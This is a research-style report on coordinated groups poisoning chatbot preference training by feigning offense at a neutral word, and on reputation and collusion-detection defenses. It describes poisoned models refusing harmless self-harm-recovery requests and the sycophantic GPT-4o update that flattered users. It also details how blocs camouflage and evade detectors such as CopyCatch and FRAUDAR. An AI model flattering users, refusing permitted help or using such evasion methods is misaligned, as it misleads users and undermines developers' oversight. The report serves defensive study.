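These results are compatible with the arithmetic. An artificial trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so adding more clean data provides almost no evidence about how to respond to it, and h in the formula for d stays near 0. But "marigold" is an ordinary word, so a larger data set normally contains more honest examples of it. To estimate how exposed a word is, a company should therefore count the honest comparisons that involve that word, not all the comparisons in its data set.

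Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the share of poisoned examples mattered in an attack without a trigger. They instructed one model to love Catholicism, removed any open references to the religion from its answers, and trained another model on them. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean; both were 40% poisoned. The attack was meant to change the model's attitude in general, so every clean example probably counteracted it.

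*LLM Hypnosis* reports a test with false financial news. With 1,000 poisoned ratings in the training data, the model, Zephyr, chose the false story 85 percent of the time when the data also included 2,000 ordinary ratings and 73 percent when it included 10,000. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters most. But the ordinary ratings had nothing to do with the false stories, and Zephyr's developers had already trained it on the same data. Honest ratings of answers about the same news would have been a harder test for the attack.

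Mathematical work has not settled whether an attacker on preference training needs more poisoned pairs as the clean data grows. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated a number of added pairs that would be enough to force a model into a chosen behavior. This number grows in proportion to the clean data. Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that an attacker needs that many pairs, but the proof shows only that that many are sufficient, and fewer might also work.

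Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples fully predicts an attack's success. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes tests on an 8-billion-parameter model in which the success rate ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending on which poisoned examples were selected, while their number stayed the same. Finding the best selection takes repeated access to a trained model. Volunteers clicking thumbs-down do not have that access, so they would probably do worse than the best laboratory attacks.

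### Two accidents at OpenAI

Laboratory models are small, and companies have safeguards that researchers cannot examine. Two mistakes at OpenAI show that flawed rewards also change how commercial chatbots behave, although neither mistake was caused by an attack.

The first is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025, which made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Besides adding the reward based on users' votes, OpenAI had changed how the chatbot used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

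OpenAI's usual tests of the update mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

The episode shows that public votes have been used to train a leading chatbot, and that they probably contributed to a change users noticed within days. It does not show how large a coordinated group would have to be to cause a similar change, because the votes came from a huge number of people who liked agreeable answers, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes.

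The second accident is closer to the marigold example because it involved individual words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175 percent more often and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. The cause was a reward intended to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76 percent of the data sets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers with these words than to other answers to the same problem.

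The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, which implies about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in its other answers. During training, the habit also spread to answers without the personality. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in those answers as in answers with the personality, even though the reward applied only to answers with it. OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers as examples for further training, which reinforced the habit.

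OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had already begun training GPT-5.5, which also overused the words, so the company added an instruction to suppress them. A reward that slightly favored a word in a small part of the system had affected several generations of models. OpenAI did not specify in its published explanation whether people or another model supplied the faulty scores, so the case is evidence about rewards in general, not about public votes.

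The goblins were also much easier to notice than a missing word would be. Users and employees could see them and complain, whereas an answer without marigolds looks normal. A reward that suppressed a word might therefore last longer.

Suppression could also reinforce itself. If a chatbot mentions marigolds in 80 percent of its answers and writes two answers independently, exactly one of the two will mention them in 32 percent of pairs. If it mentions them in only 3 percent of its answers, the share of such pairs falls to about 6 percent. The next round of training would then include far fewer honest comparisons involving the word, and the bloc would need fewer votes to keep the word's score low.

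### Which judgments developers use

A group of ordinary users can affect a chatbot's training only to the extent that its developer uses their ratings. That use differs even within one company, as Meta's two projects show. When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update, it did not say how much weight users' votes had. Votes can also influence which model OpenAI releases, because it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates when it tests a new version on a small number of users.

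It is harder for a bloc to join a pool of vetted annotators than to rate answers as members of the public. But vetted annotators judge fewer answers than the public does, so a bloc that got in would face fewer honest comparisons for any rare word. Forty is a realistic number there, and the bloc had its largest effect at that number in the arithmetic above. Statistical methods for combining raters' judgments can limit what the bloc gains by voting dishonestly.

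With AI feedback, a language model judges the answers instead of the public. However, Baumgärtner and colleagues note that these judges are also trained on human preferences. If a poisoned judge had learned to mark down answers that mention marigolds, it would do so in every comparison.

In mathematics and programming, a developer can train a model without anyone's opinions by checking answers automatically and rewarding the correct ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to poison, as long as the developer also controls the computers that generate the answers. But no automatic check can establish whether a word is offensive, which is the question manufactured offense exploits, so developers still need people, or models trained by people, to judge it.

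None of these experiments trained a chatbot on ratings from a group feigning offense at a neutral word. The closest is another test by Wu and colleagues, who taught two models to refuse harmless requests for help with recovering from self-harm or preventing overdoses. Of the 13,300 training examples, 266 showed such a request followed by a refusal. The model with 3 billion parameters then refused 92 percent of new requests on those subjects, and the one with 4 billion refused almost 100 percent.

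At the same time, the models became much more likely to answer harmless questions on other sensitive subjects. Their scores on a test of unnecessary refusals rose from 53 to 90 and from 50 to 87. The test contained no questions on the two poisoned subjects, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the new data had made the models less likely to refuse harmless questions.

That attack used written refusals for the models to imitate, and it targeted topics that were already sensitive. In the same study, poisoned preferences had a much weaker effect than poisoned examples to imitate, although the researchers used the preferences for a different goal. To test manufactured offense directly, researchers would need to have some raters vote against a neutral word while others voted honestly, and then count how often the trained chatbot avoided the word when it would have been useful.

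## Rater reputation and limits on fake accounts

In the examples so far, the marigold bloc's votes have counted as much as anyone else's. A company can instead give little weight to raters with a record of careless or dishonest ratings, and it can make it harder to get large numbers of accounts. Both measures help against crude attacks, but people who plan to lie about one word can keep a good record by being honest about everything else.

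### Estimating labels and accuracy together

A company can't grade its raters directly, because it doesn't know the true label of most texts. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with patient records. Their method estimates the true answers and the observers' error rates from the same data.

For a yes-or-no question such as "is this offensive?", each rater has two numbers. α is the chance that the rater marks an offensive text as offensive, and β is the chance that the rater marks a harmless text as harmless. The method has four steps:

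1. Guess each text's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the current labels to estimate α and β, and estimate π, the share of texts that are offensive.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each text is offensive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, write out the formula for step 3:

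probability that the text is offensive = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

A is the chance that the raters would give these answers if the text were offensive. It is the product of α for each rater who marked the text as offensive and 1 − α for each who marked it as harmless. B is the same chance if the text were harmless, with 1 − β in place of α and β in place of 1 − α. When the method returns to step 2, a text with a 70 percent probability of being offensive counts as 0.7 of an offensive text and 0.3 of a harmless one.

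Suppose half of all texts are offensive, and three raters are right 90, 70 and 60 percent of the time on both offensive and harmless texts. The best rater marks a text as harmless and the other two mark it as offensive. The probability of these ratings is A = 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if the text is offensive and B = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if it is harmless. The best rater therefore outweighs the other two, and the text has only a 28 percent chance of being offensive.

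Dawid and Skene use two numbers per rater because a single accuracy score can mislead. If 90 percent of posts are harmless, someone who marks every post as harmless is right 90 percent of the time but tells the company nothing. The method would estimate α at 0 and β at 1 for this rater, so their answers would cancel out of the formula.

Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, note that the procedure reaches only a local optimum, a result that small changes can't improve but that may not be the best overall. The result can therefore depend on the first guess, which a bloc that held the majority on many texts could spoil.

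If a rater is equally accurate on both kinds of text, with accuracy p, the method amounts to giving each vote the weight

ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

A rater whose accuracy is below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so votes from a bloc whose members lied about everything would count toward the opposite label. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) explains that these weights give the fewest errors possible if raters err independently, both labels are equally common and the company knows each rater's true accuracy.

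In practice the company has to estimate accuracy, so the formula can give new accounts too much weight. Someone who has answered five questions, all correctly, has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyze a more cautious weight for small samples, p − ½, which cannot exceed one half.

### Good records as camouflage

Seven people judge the sentence "I planted marigolds along the path". Three belong to the bloc and have earned an accuracy of 0.9 through honest work on other posts. The other four are honest, with an accuracy of 0.8. If the three mark the sentence as offensive and the four mark it as harmless, the weights are

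bloc: 3 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 6.6

honest raters: 4 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 5.5

With reputation weights, the bloc always wins. In a simple majority vote, the honest raters would win whenever all four judged the sentence correctly, which would happen about 41 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent. The more sophisticated method is therefore worse in this case.

Lying does little damage to the reputations of the bloc's members. Even if the company recognized every lie, each member could give false answers on 40 posts in 1,000 before four unanimous honest raters could outvote the bloc's three members. The company probably wouldn't recognize the lies, because it grades raters against the winning labels. Whenever the bloc won the vote, its false answers would count as correct and the honest answers as mistakes.

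The bloc would need more members if offensive posts were rare. When one post in ten is offensive, the full Dawid–Skene formula adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the harmless side, which is equivalent to one more harmless vote from a rater with an accuracy of 0.9. The three colluders would then lose to four unanimous honest raters, but a fourth colluder would put the bloc ahead again.

Miao and colleagues designed an attack based on the same principle. The attackers agree with honest raters on items where they cannot change the result, and give false answers only where they might.

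Dawid–Skene can go wrong without any attack when people judge some things well and others badly. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item. Dawid–Skene gives most of the weight to workers who are expert in only one type and then mislabels the other, while majority voting does fairly well. The bloc's members make themselves look like experts on everything, although their answers about marigolds are worthless.

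A company could estimate each person's accuracy separately for each topic, but few people will have judged enough posts about a rare word. It could also cap each rater's weight. If the cap were the weight of a rater with an accuracy of 0.8, the three colluders would have a combined weight of 4.2 and lose to the four honest raters, but the cap would also waste some of what the best honest raters know. Neither change corrects the formula's underlying error of treating three coordinated votes as three independent pieces of evidence.

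### Hidden test questions

Companies that hire annotators often mix in questions whose answers they already know. This works well for factual tasks, such as judging whether a picture shows a bus. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions has only about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, so a short test exposes most people who click at random.

Offensiveness is harder to test because people can sincerely disagree about it. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that methods for inferring the truth from a crowd assume one answer that holds for everyone, whereas personal opinions are subjective. A fair test question about offense therefore has to be a clear case, such as an undisputed slur or a plainly innocent sentence. The bloc's members would have no reason to get those wrong, and each right answer would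 improve their record.

If the company already suspected a campaign, it could add test questions about marigolds. Members of the bloc would then have to answer honestly or damage their reputations. But to write the answer key, the company would have to decide in advance what the word means, and the key could go out of date. A company that had permanently marked the OK hand sign as harmless in 2017 would later have penalized annotators who noticed its hateful uses.

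### Trust that starts from known good accounts

Telling which of two opposing camps is honest requires knowledge beyond their votes, though a small amount can be enough. If one camp calls a set of posts offensive and the other calls them harmless, the posts may be offensive and the first camp 90 percent accurate, or the posts may be harmless and the first camp 10 percent accurate. Both explanations fit the votes equally well.

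Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who moderates the moderators?*, studied this problem for sites that rely on viewers' ratings to find abuse. They found that no method can do better than a random guess without some knowledge of the raters. If the site can identify a single rater who is right more than half the time, their algorithms can identify abusive posts with an error that quickly approaches zero as ratings accumulate. Accuracy falls as more raters try to manipulate the result. A trusted rater also does little to expose colluders who camouflage themselves by rating ordinary posts honestly, since they will agree with that rater most of the time.

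EigenTrust extends trust outward from several known good accounts. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users offered fake files. Each user divides one unit of trust among the people who have supplied them with genuine files. The system then repeatedly calculates

new trust = (1 − a) × (trust from others, weighted by their own trust) + a × (fixed share for known good accounts),

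where a is a constant between 0 and 1. A similar system for moderation could let trusted reviewers pass trust to people whose flags they had found accurate.

This formula limits what a bloc can gain by vouching for itself. Suppose its members trust only one another, none of them is among the known good accounts, and honest users give the bloc a share ε of their trust. The bloc's share of all trust, T, then settles at

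T = (1 − a)ε / (a + (1 − a)ε).

If a is 0.1, T is 0 when honest users give the bloc no trust, about 8 percent when they give it 1 percent of their trust, and about 47 percent when they give it 10 percent. The formula does not include the number of accounts in the bloc, so adding sybil accounts helps the bloc only if honest users come to trust them.

In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, a group that made up 40 percent of the network and always supplied fake files caused about 87 percent of downloads to be fake without EigenTrust and about 10 percent with it. Malicious users were more effective against EigenTrust when they disguised themselves by supplying genuine files half the time, which made 28 percent of all downloads fake.

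Dividing the work was even more efficient. Some members behaved perfectly, earned trust and passed it to others who supplied only fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, the attackers got about 5,000 downloads of fakes, twice as many as with ordinary camouflage. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues likewise found that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack by two kinds of malicious users. A marigold campaign could do the same, with some accounts filing only accurate reports and vouching for others that file false ones.

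Other sybil defenses use friendships on social networks in much the same way. One person can create a thousand accounts but will struggle to persuade a thousand real people to befriend them. Methods such as SybilGuard look for regions with few links to the rest of the network, and limit how many accounts they accept across each link. They work poorly if people readily accept requests from strangers. They also can't exclude real people with real friends, such as many of the operators in the Vietnamese mass-reporting network that Meta removed. A company that collects thumbs-down votes on chatbot answers usually has no friendship network to examine.

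### Limiting the damage each account can do

The influence limiter limits the harm each account can do before it has been useful, without trying to identify which accounts are dishonest. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes it for systems that predict what a person will like. Each time someone rates an item, the system records how much that rating changed the prediction. When the person receiving the recommendation later rates the item, the system can check whether the change made the prediction better or worse.

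The designer chooses n, the largest number of fake accounts to defend against, and c, the most total damage to allow. A new account can do at most c/n damage. It earns more influence as its ratings improve predictions, but the damage it does can never exceed the good it has already done by more than c/n. An attacker with up to n accounts can therefore cause at most c net damage.

To provide this guarantee, the system ignores some of the information from honest newcomers until they have proved themselves. The information lost from each honest rater grows only with the logarithm of n/c. If c is 1, raising n from 1,000 to 1 million roughly doubles the upper bound on that loss. However, Resnick and Sami prove that every equally robust system must lose information at this rate in the worst case, so no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

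Manufactured offense exposes weaknesses in the guarantee. It covers only net damage across all items, so a bloc could earn credit by improving predictions about thousands of ordinary posts, then use it to mislead the system about posts on marigolds. This would hurt gardeners even though the system as a whole would be no worse off. The guarantee also covers only a rating's immediate effect, whereas poisoned training data does its harm later. And it depends on a trustworthy verdict on each item, which for a disputed word might have to come from reviewers who could be mistaken.

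### Caps, account age and proof of personhood

Simpler measures are easier to add to an existing system. Bursztein advises companies to limit how many training examples each user can contribute, or to give each additional report from the same user less weight. If a user's first report counts fully, the second as a half, the third as a third and so on, 25 reports have a combined weight of 3.8. The 5,000 reports from the bloc's 200 accounts, at 25 each, would then count as about 760.

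Caps protect common words much better than rare ones. In the earlier reward-model example, the bloc had to cast 25 votes per account to lower a common word's score by 2.40. If each account could vote only once on the word, the score would fall by 0.34. But for a rare word with only 40 honest comparisons, the bloc lowered the score by 2.40 with one vote per account, so this cap would not have affected it.

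A cap also discards good reports. On Yahoo Answers, the people who flagged most also had the most flags upheld. Attackers can get around a cap by getting more accounts, and Bursztein blames widespread rate limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

A company could give less weight to new accounts, which would slow down anyone who had just created 200 of them. It would also delay honest newcomers, who may be the first to notice a new slur. Attackers can prepare by letting accounts age. The owners of the dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan may have been doing this. EigenTrust reserves 10 percent of download choices for users with no trust so that newcomers can build a reputation. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could flood this group with disposable accounts and crowd out honest newcomers.

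Proof of personhood is a check that each account belongs to a different person. A service might ask for an identity document, a live video or an iris scan. Cryptography can let people show a website that they have passed without revealing who they are, but the service doing the check may still hold sensitive data. People who lack documents, or have good reason to fear being identified, may be unable or unwilling to take part. If they include members of groups that real slurs target, the company will lose judgments it badly needs.

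Proof of personhood would stop one person from posing as 200, but it would not stop 200 real people who had agreed to act offended, which is how the 4chan campaigns worked. It also shows only that a person registered the account, and that person could sell access or let software do the rating.

### What AI agents change

Raters used to need hours of human work to build a good record. Suppose a platform gives an account full weight after 500 judgments. At 10 seconds per judgment and $15 an hour, preparing one account would cost about $21, and preparing 200 would cost about $4,200. If a language model could make each judgment for a twentieth of a cent, preparing all 200 would cost $50.

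Models are probably accurate enough to earn an ordinary rater's reputation. In Hu's tests, GPT-5.4-mini was about as accurate as the raters in the camouflage example. An agent could build that reputation at almost no cost and then give false answers only about marigolds.

The attacker would still have to get the accounts. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making new users solve a puzzle that computers couldn't, such as reading distorted text in an image. Current models can read many such images, so this now adds little to the cost of an account. The accounts Meta found in Pakistan suggest that accounts can be mass-produced. Someone in Albania allegedly received $1,800 to take down several accounts. If that's true, some customers will also pay far more than the automated work would cost.

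This evidence is indirect, because Hu did not test agents that build reputations and Meta linked the dormant accounts to fraud. It suggests that agents will most weaken defenses that rely on effort, such as activity requirements and puzzles, and will matter less where an account needs a verified person or the trust of a known reviewer. Their effect on the influence limiter should be between these two. Its designer can plan for many more fake accounts with a modest loss of information, but has to guess the number in advance.

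### Trusted flaggers in European law

Article 22 of the European Union's Digital Services Act uses reputation to prioritize reports of illegal content. Platforms must first handle reports from trusted flaggers, which are organizations accredited by a national regulator for a particular subject area. The regulator checks their expertise, their independence from platforms and the accuracy of their work. Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports, and the regulator can suspend or revoke their status if their notices are often inaccurate or poorly supported.

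Under Article 23, a platform must stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their total notices these were, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

These rules would catch a careless bloc more easily than a careful one. An account that sent only 25 absurd complaints about flower beds might well be suspended. An account that also sent 200 valid notices would be much less likely to be, because only 11 percent of its notices would be unfounded. Complaints about planted posts that used "marigold" as an insult might not be manifestly unfounded. The articles also concern illegal content, while many complaints about offensive words involve only a platform's own rules.

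In *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers in late 2025, when 46 organizations had the status. They concluded that accreditation makes platforms more likely to act and quicker to do so. They did not interview platforms or regulators, so this conclusion relies on the flaggers' own experience.

Trusted flagger status takes a lot of work to get and keep. One organization spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours on its application. None of the organizations received extra money for the role, and some staff fitted it in around their other duties. Platforms also slowed down these flaggers, whom regulators had already judged reliable, by capping what they could submit. Meta accepted 20 web addresses at a time, while another organization described a limit of 10, entered through a link that expired after an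 hour.

Reputation was easier to establish where the law was clear. An organization that reported counterfeit goods and similar violations had a very high success rate and described its cases as more clear-cut than political content. Others struggled to decide what was illegal. One organization requires two people to assess every item, which could also help if campaigners tried to persuade it that an innocent word was hateful.

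Trusted flaggers can also help victims of false reports. One interviewee's organization helps credible users recover accounts they lost after others misused the reporting system. But Sekwenz and colleagues warn that accreditation takes so much unpaid work that some communities may have no trusted flagger. For example, a small gardening society would be unlikely to spend 200 hours on an application in case someone tried to get the word "marigold" treated as offensive.

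## Detecting raters who act together, and telling them from sincere ones

Reputation systems score each account on its own record, so they can miss a group whose members are honest about everything except marigolds. A company can also compare accounts. Accounts that follow a common plan may flag the same posts, act within the same minutes, write similar comments, or agree more often than the posts themselves explain. Sincere people sometimes do all of these things too, so a company that has found a coordinated group still has to work out whether its members are really offended.

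### How much agreement is suspicious

Suppose two accounts each flag 50 of the 100,000 posts published on a site in a week. If both chose at random, they would share an average of 50 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.025 flagged posts, and the chance of sharing 12 or more would be less than one in 10²⁸. An overlap of 12 would therefore be strong evidence that they acted together.

But nobody reads 100,000 posts. If the two accounts belong to the same gardening forum and saw only the same 200 posts, chance predicts an overlap of 50 × 50 / 200 = 12.5. They would then share 12 or more about two times in three. In general,

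expected overlap = C × p × q,

where C is the number of posts that both accounts saw, and p and q are the shares of those posts that each account flagged. A company therefore needs to record which posts it showed to each account as well as which ones the account flagged. It knows this exactly for hired annotators, because it assigns their work. Two chatbot users hardly ever rate the same answer, so there the company would have to compare how they rate answers that share a word or topic.

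The content of the posts also affects the overlap. If 20 of the 200 posts contained threats, two honest users might both flag all 20 and pick their other 30 at random from the remaining 180. Their flags would overlap on 20 + 30 × 30 / 180 = 25 posts on average, twice as many as the simpler calculation gives.

Overall agreement is a poor way to detect a bloc that lies only about posts containing one word. Two independent annotators who are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of posts. If two bloc members judge the same 1,000 posts, give matching labels to the 40 that mention marigolds and work independently on the rest, they agree on 82.7 percent. The difference is smaller than ordinary random variation.

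On the 40 marigold posts, however, both members are wrong every time, whereas two independent annotators would both be wrong on about one post in 100. But the company has to know which word to examine. If it tested 50,000 words and investigated every result that would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand, it would expect 50 false alarms for each pair of annotators. It also has to know the right labels, or at least how other people judged the same posts, since a confusing sentence can lead independent annotators to make the same mistake.

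### Looking for accounts that act at the same time

Facebook developed one of the best-known timing methods to find people who inflated Like counts on its Pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) is based on the observation that accounts are costly to obtain, so an attacker has to reuse them across many Pages. The method needs only a list of which account liked which Page and when.

The operator sets a minimum number of accounts, n, a minimum number of Pages, m, and the length of a time window. A group of at least n accounts is suspicious if they all liked the same m or more Pages and their Likes for each Page fell within one window. Each Page has its own window, so accounts that act together in January and again in July still count as a group. To allow for imperfect coordination, the operator can require each account to match on only, say, 90 percent of the Pages.

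Finding all such groups exactly would take too much computing, so the large-scale version of CopyCatch searches outward from thousands of random starting points:

1. Pick one Like at random and note its Page and time.
2. Find other accounts that liked the Page at about that time.
3. Look for more Pages that many of these accounts liked close together in time.
4. Drop accounts that match too few of the Pages, then adjust the time windows and the choice of Pages to fit the accounts that remain.
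5. Repeat for several rounds and report groups that are large enough.

Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly selected groups that the system caught in February 2013 and found that the Likes in all of them came from deceit. Malicious browser extensions accounted for 13 groups and fake accounts for only 5, so many of the accounts probably belonged to real people who did not know what their browsers were doing. Because this check covered only groups the system had caught, the researchers planted attacks in artificial data to estimate what it missed. In a single run, the system found nearly all the attackers in large groups but had trouble with groups of exactly the minimum size.

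To illustrate how this limits an attacker, the researchers used n = 20, m = 5 and a one-week window, which are not Facebook's real settings. Someone with 1,000 accounts could like four Pages with all of them, but only 19 could then like any further Page that week. Without the system, all 1,000 could like every Page at once.

The marigold group could stay under these limits by spreading its flags over several weeks. It could also divide 190 of its 200 accounts into ten teams of 19 and give each team different posts. No group of 20 accounts would then share a target, however many posts they flagged.

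A group that wants to poison a word can evade detection even more easily, because its members don't need to flag the same posts. In the earlier example, each of the 200 accounts flagged 25 different posts, so no two of them shared a target. If the platform treated the word itself as the target, there would be only one target, and CopyCatch with m = 5 would never report the group. Lowering m to 1 would make any 20 people who complained about the same word in a week look suspicious.

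A later Facebook system, SynchroTrap, copes better with repeated actions on one target. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, treat two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a Page or an internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is

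matched actions / (all actions by both accounts − matched actions).

If two accounts each flag 25 marigold posts in a week and 15 of the flags match, their similarity is 15 / (50 − 15), or about 0.43. The system links accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and reports large groups of linked accounts. In one month of 2013 it found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security team inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99 percent of the sampled accounts were malicious in every type of activity it checked.

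Cao and colleagues attribute much of this success to the constraints on paid attackers, who have few computers and must meet their customers' deadlines, which forces their accounts to act together. Volunteers from a forum use their own phones and can complain whenever they like, though a new thread may send many of them to the same posts on the same evening. Honest people in one time zone also tend to be online at the same hours, so some of their actions match by chance.

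Attackers can evade SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over more time or more targets. The researchers proved an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target without detection, but the limit is too high to give much reassurance. For one-hour matches over a week, it is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true limit is presumably far lower, but the proof does not show by how much.

### Looking for unusually dense groups

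Another approach ignores time and looks for a set of accounts and targets with far more links between them than usual. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed such a method to resist camouflage. Its input is a list of links, such as which account reviewed which product or flagged which post. In its simplest form, it gives every set of accounts and targets the score

number of links within the set / (number of accounts + number of targets).

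FRAUDAR starts with all the accounts and targets on the site. It repeatedly removes whichever one contributes least to the total, until none are left. It calculates the score at every step and reports the set that scored highest. Hooi and colleagues proved that this set always scores at least half as high as the best possible one.

The full version gives less weight to links to popular targets, because a famous singer will have many followers without fraud. Camouflage fails because the weight depends only on how many accounts are linked to the target. Bloc members who also flag thousands of real threats add links outside the suspicious set, but do not change the number or weight of the links inside it. If the method instead gave less weight to very active accounts, attackers could lower their score by flagging more.

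The researchers ran FRAUDAR on data from 2009 with 1.47 billion follows on Twitter. It picked out 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68 percent of all possible links between the two sides. Labelers who did not know which accounts the method had selected then examined a sample:

| Accounts | Labeled fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the dense group | 57% |
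| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Other accounts with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Other accounts chosen at random | 12% |

The group clearly contained a lot of fraud, and many members had advertised services for gaining followers. But the labelers found no clear sign of fraud in 43 percent of the followers they examined. Some of these may still have been fraudulent, but a platform that suspended the entire group would risk punishing many people only because of their links.

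Hooi and colleagues also calculated how dense a fraudulent group could be without being caught. On TripAdvisor data, 50 accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 businesses could have made less than 2 percent of the possible links between them without being caught. The limit depends on the site, because attackers can hide if honest users already form groups that are just as dense.

It also depends on how a bloc divides its work. Suppose the 200 marigold accounts send 5,000 flags in three different ways:

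| Targets | Accounts and posts in the set | Links per account or post |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 accounts flag the same 25 posts | 225 | 22.2 |
| Ten teams of 20 each flag their own 25 posts | 45 per team | 11.1 |
| Every account flags 25 different posts | 5,200 | 0.96 |

The third plan creates no dense pattern for the method to find. A platform could adapt the method by treating the word as a single target and counting every flag as a link, which would raise the bloc's score to 5,000 / 201, or about 25. If 5,000 unconnected people each complained once, the score would be only about 1, so the adapted method can tell a small, persistent group from a broad public reaction. But it can't tell whether that group is sincere. Twenty volunteers at an anti-racism charity who each reported a real new slur 25 times would score 500 / 21, or about 24.

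### Copied answers and shared mistakes

Researchers have studied a related problem in paid crowd work, where workers can copy answers to save effort. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) describes copying as common, especially in questionnaires, and points out that it undermines most methods for inferring the truth from a crowd because they treat workers as independent.

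Agreement with the majority is a poor sign of copying, because careful workers also tend to agree with it. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) studied forecasters who could see a chart of other people's average forecast. It measured how far each person's answers were from that average and found one cluster of workers who seemed most likely to copy, although the differences between clusters were not definite. An unusual mistake shared by two people is better evidence. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes research from 2014 that looked for raters who departed from the average in the same way across many tasks. The survey calls this "non-adversarial" collusion, since people can depend on one another without meaning harm.

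Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of coordination when raters label offensiveness. If a question has 100 equally tempting wrong answers, two people who independently get it wrong have only a 1 percent chance of choosing the same one. But if the question is yes-or-no, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer. Raters' written comments are better evidence. If 200 reports include the same odd sentence about the history of the word "marigold", the people who wrote them almost certainly had a common source. However, a language model can now write 200 different versions of the same argument at almost no cost.

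Some methods reduce the influence of colluders without identifying them. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested a correction for differences in which tasks workers choose to answer. The researchers added simulated colluders who all gave the same label, until malicious workers supplied half of all labels. Ordinary methods became less accurate as the number of colluders grew, and the correction consistently improved accuracy. But these colluders answered every task, unlike honest workers. This kind of correction gives less weight to labels from people who were likely to answer anyway, so it might not help against colluders who answer as selectively as honest workers.

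### When most raters may be malicious

In theory, a company can get useful judgments even if most of its raters are working against it. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a company that wants to select the best items on its site. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, while the rest can collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The company doesn't know which raters are reliable, but it can judge a small number of items itself.

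If reliable raters are in the minority, the operator can't tell from votes alone who is honest, as with the two opposing camps described earlier. Malicious raters could copy the reliable ones' behavior exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items, so the operator needs its own judgments as well.

Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a cluster that contains at least a fraction α of all raters. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. If 20 percent of raters are reliable, the operator has at most five clusters to choose from and can pick the one that agrees best with a few of the operator's own ratings. In practice, two raters seldom judge the same items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it looks for a simple overall pattern that would explain the ratings and uses it to fill in the missing ones.

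Let β be the share of items the operator wants to select and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the proof requires about

1 / (β α³ ε⁴) ratings from each rater, and

1 / (β ε²) ratings from the operator.

Surprisingly, neither the number of ratings needed from each person nor the number needed from the operator grows with the size of the site. But the number per person can be very large. With α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, each person must supply 2.5 million ratings and the operator 200. Steinhardt and colleagues say their requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, so the result shows what is possible in principle more than it shows how to run a moderation team.

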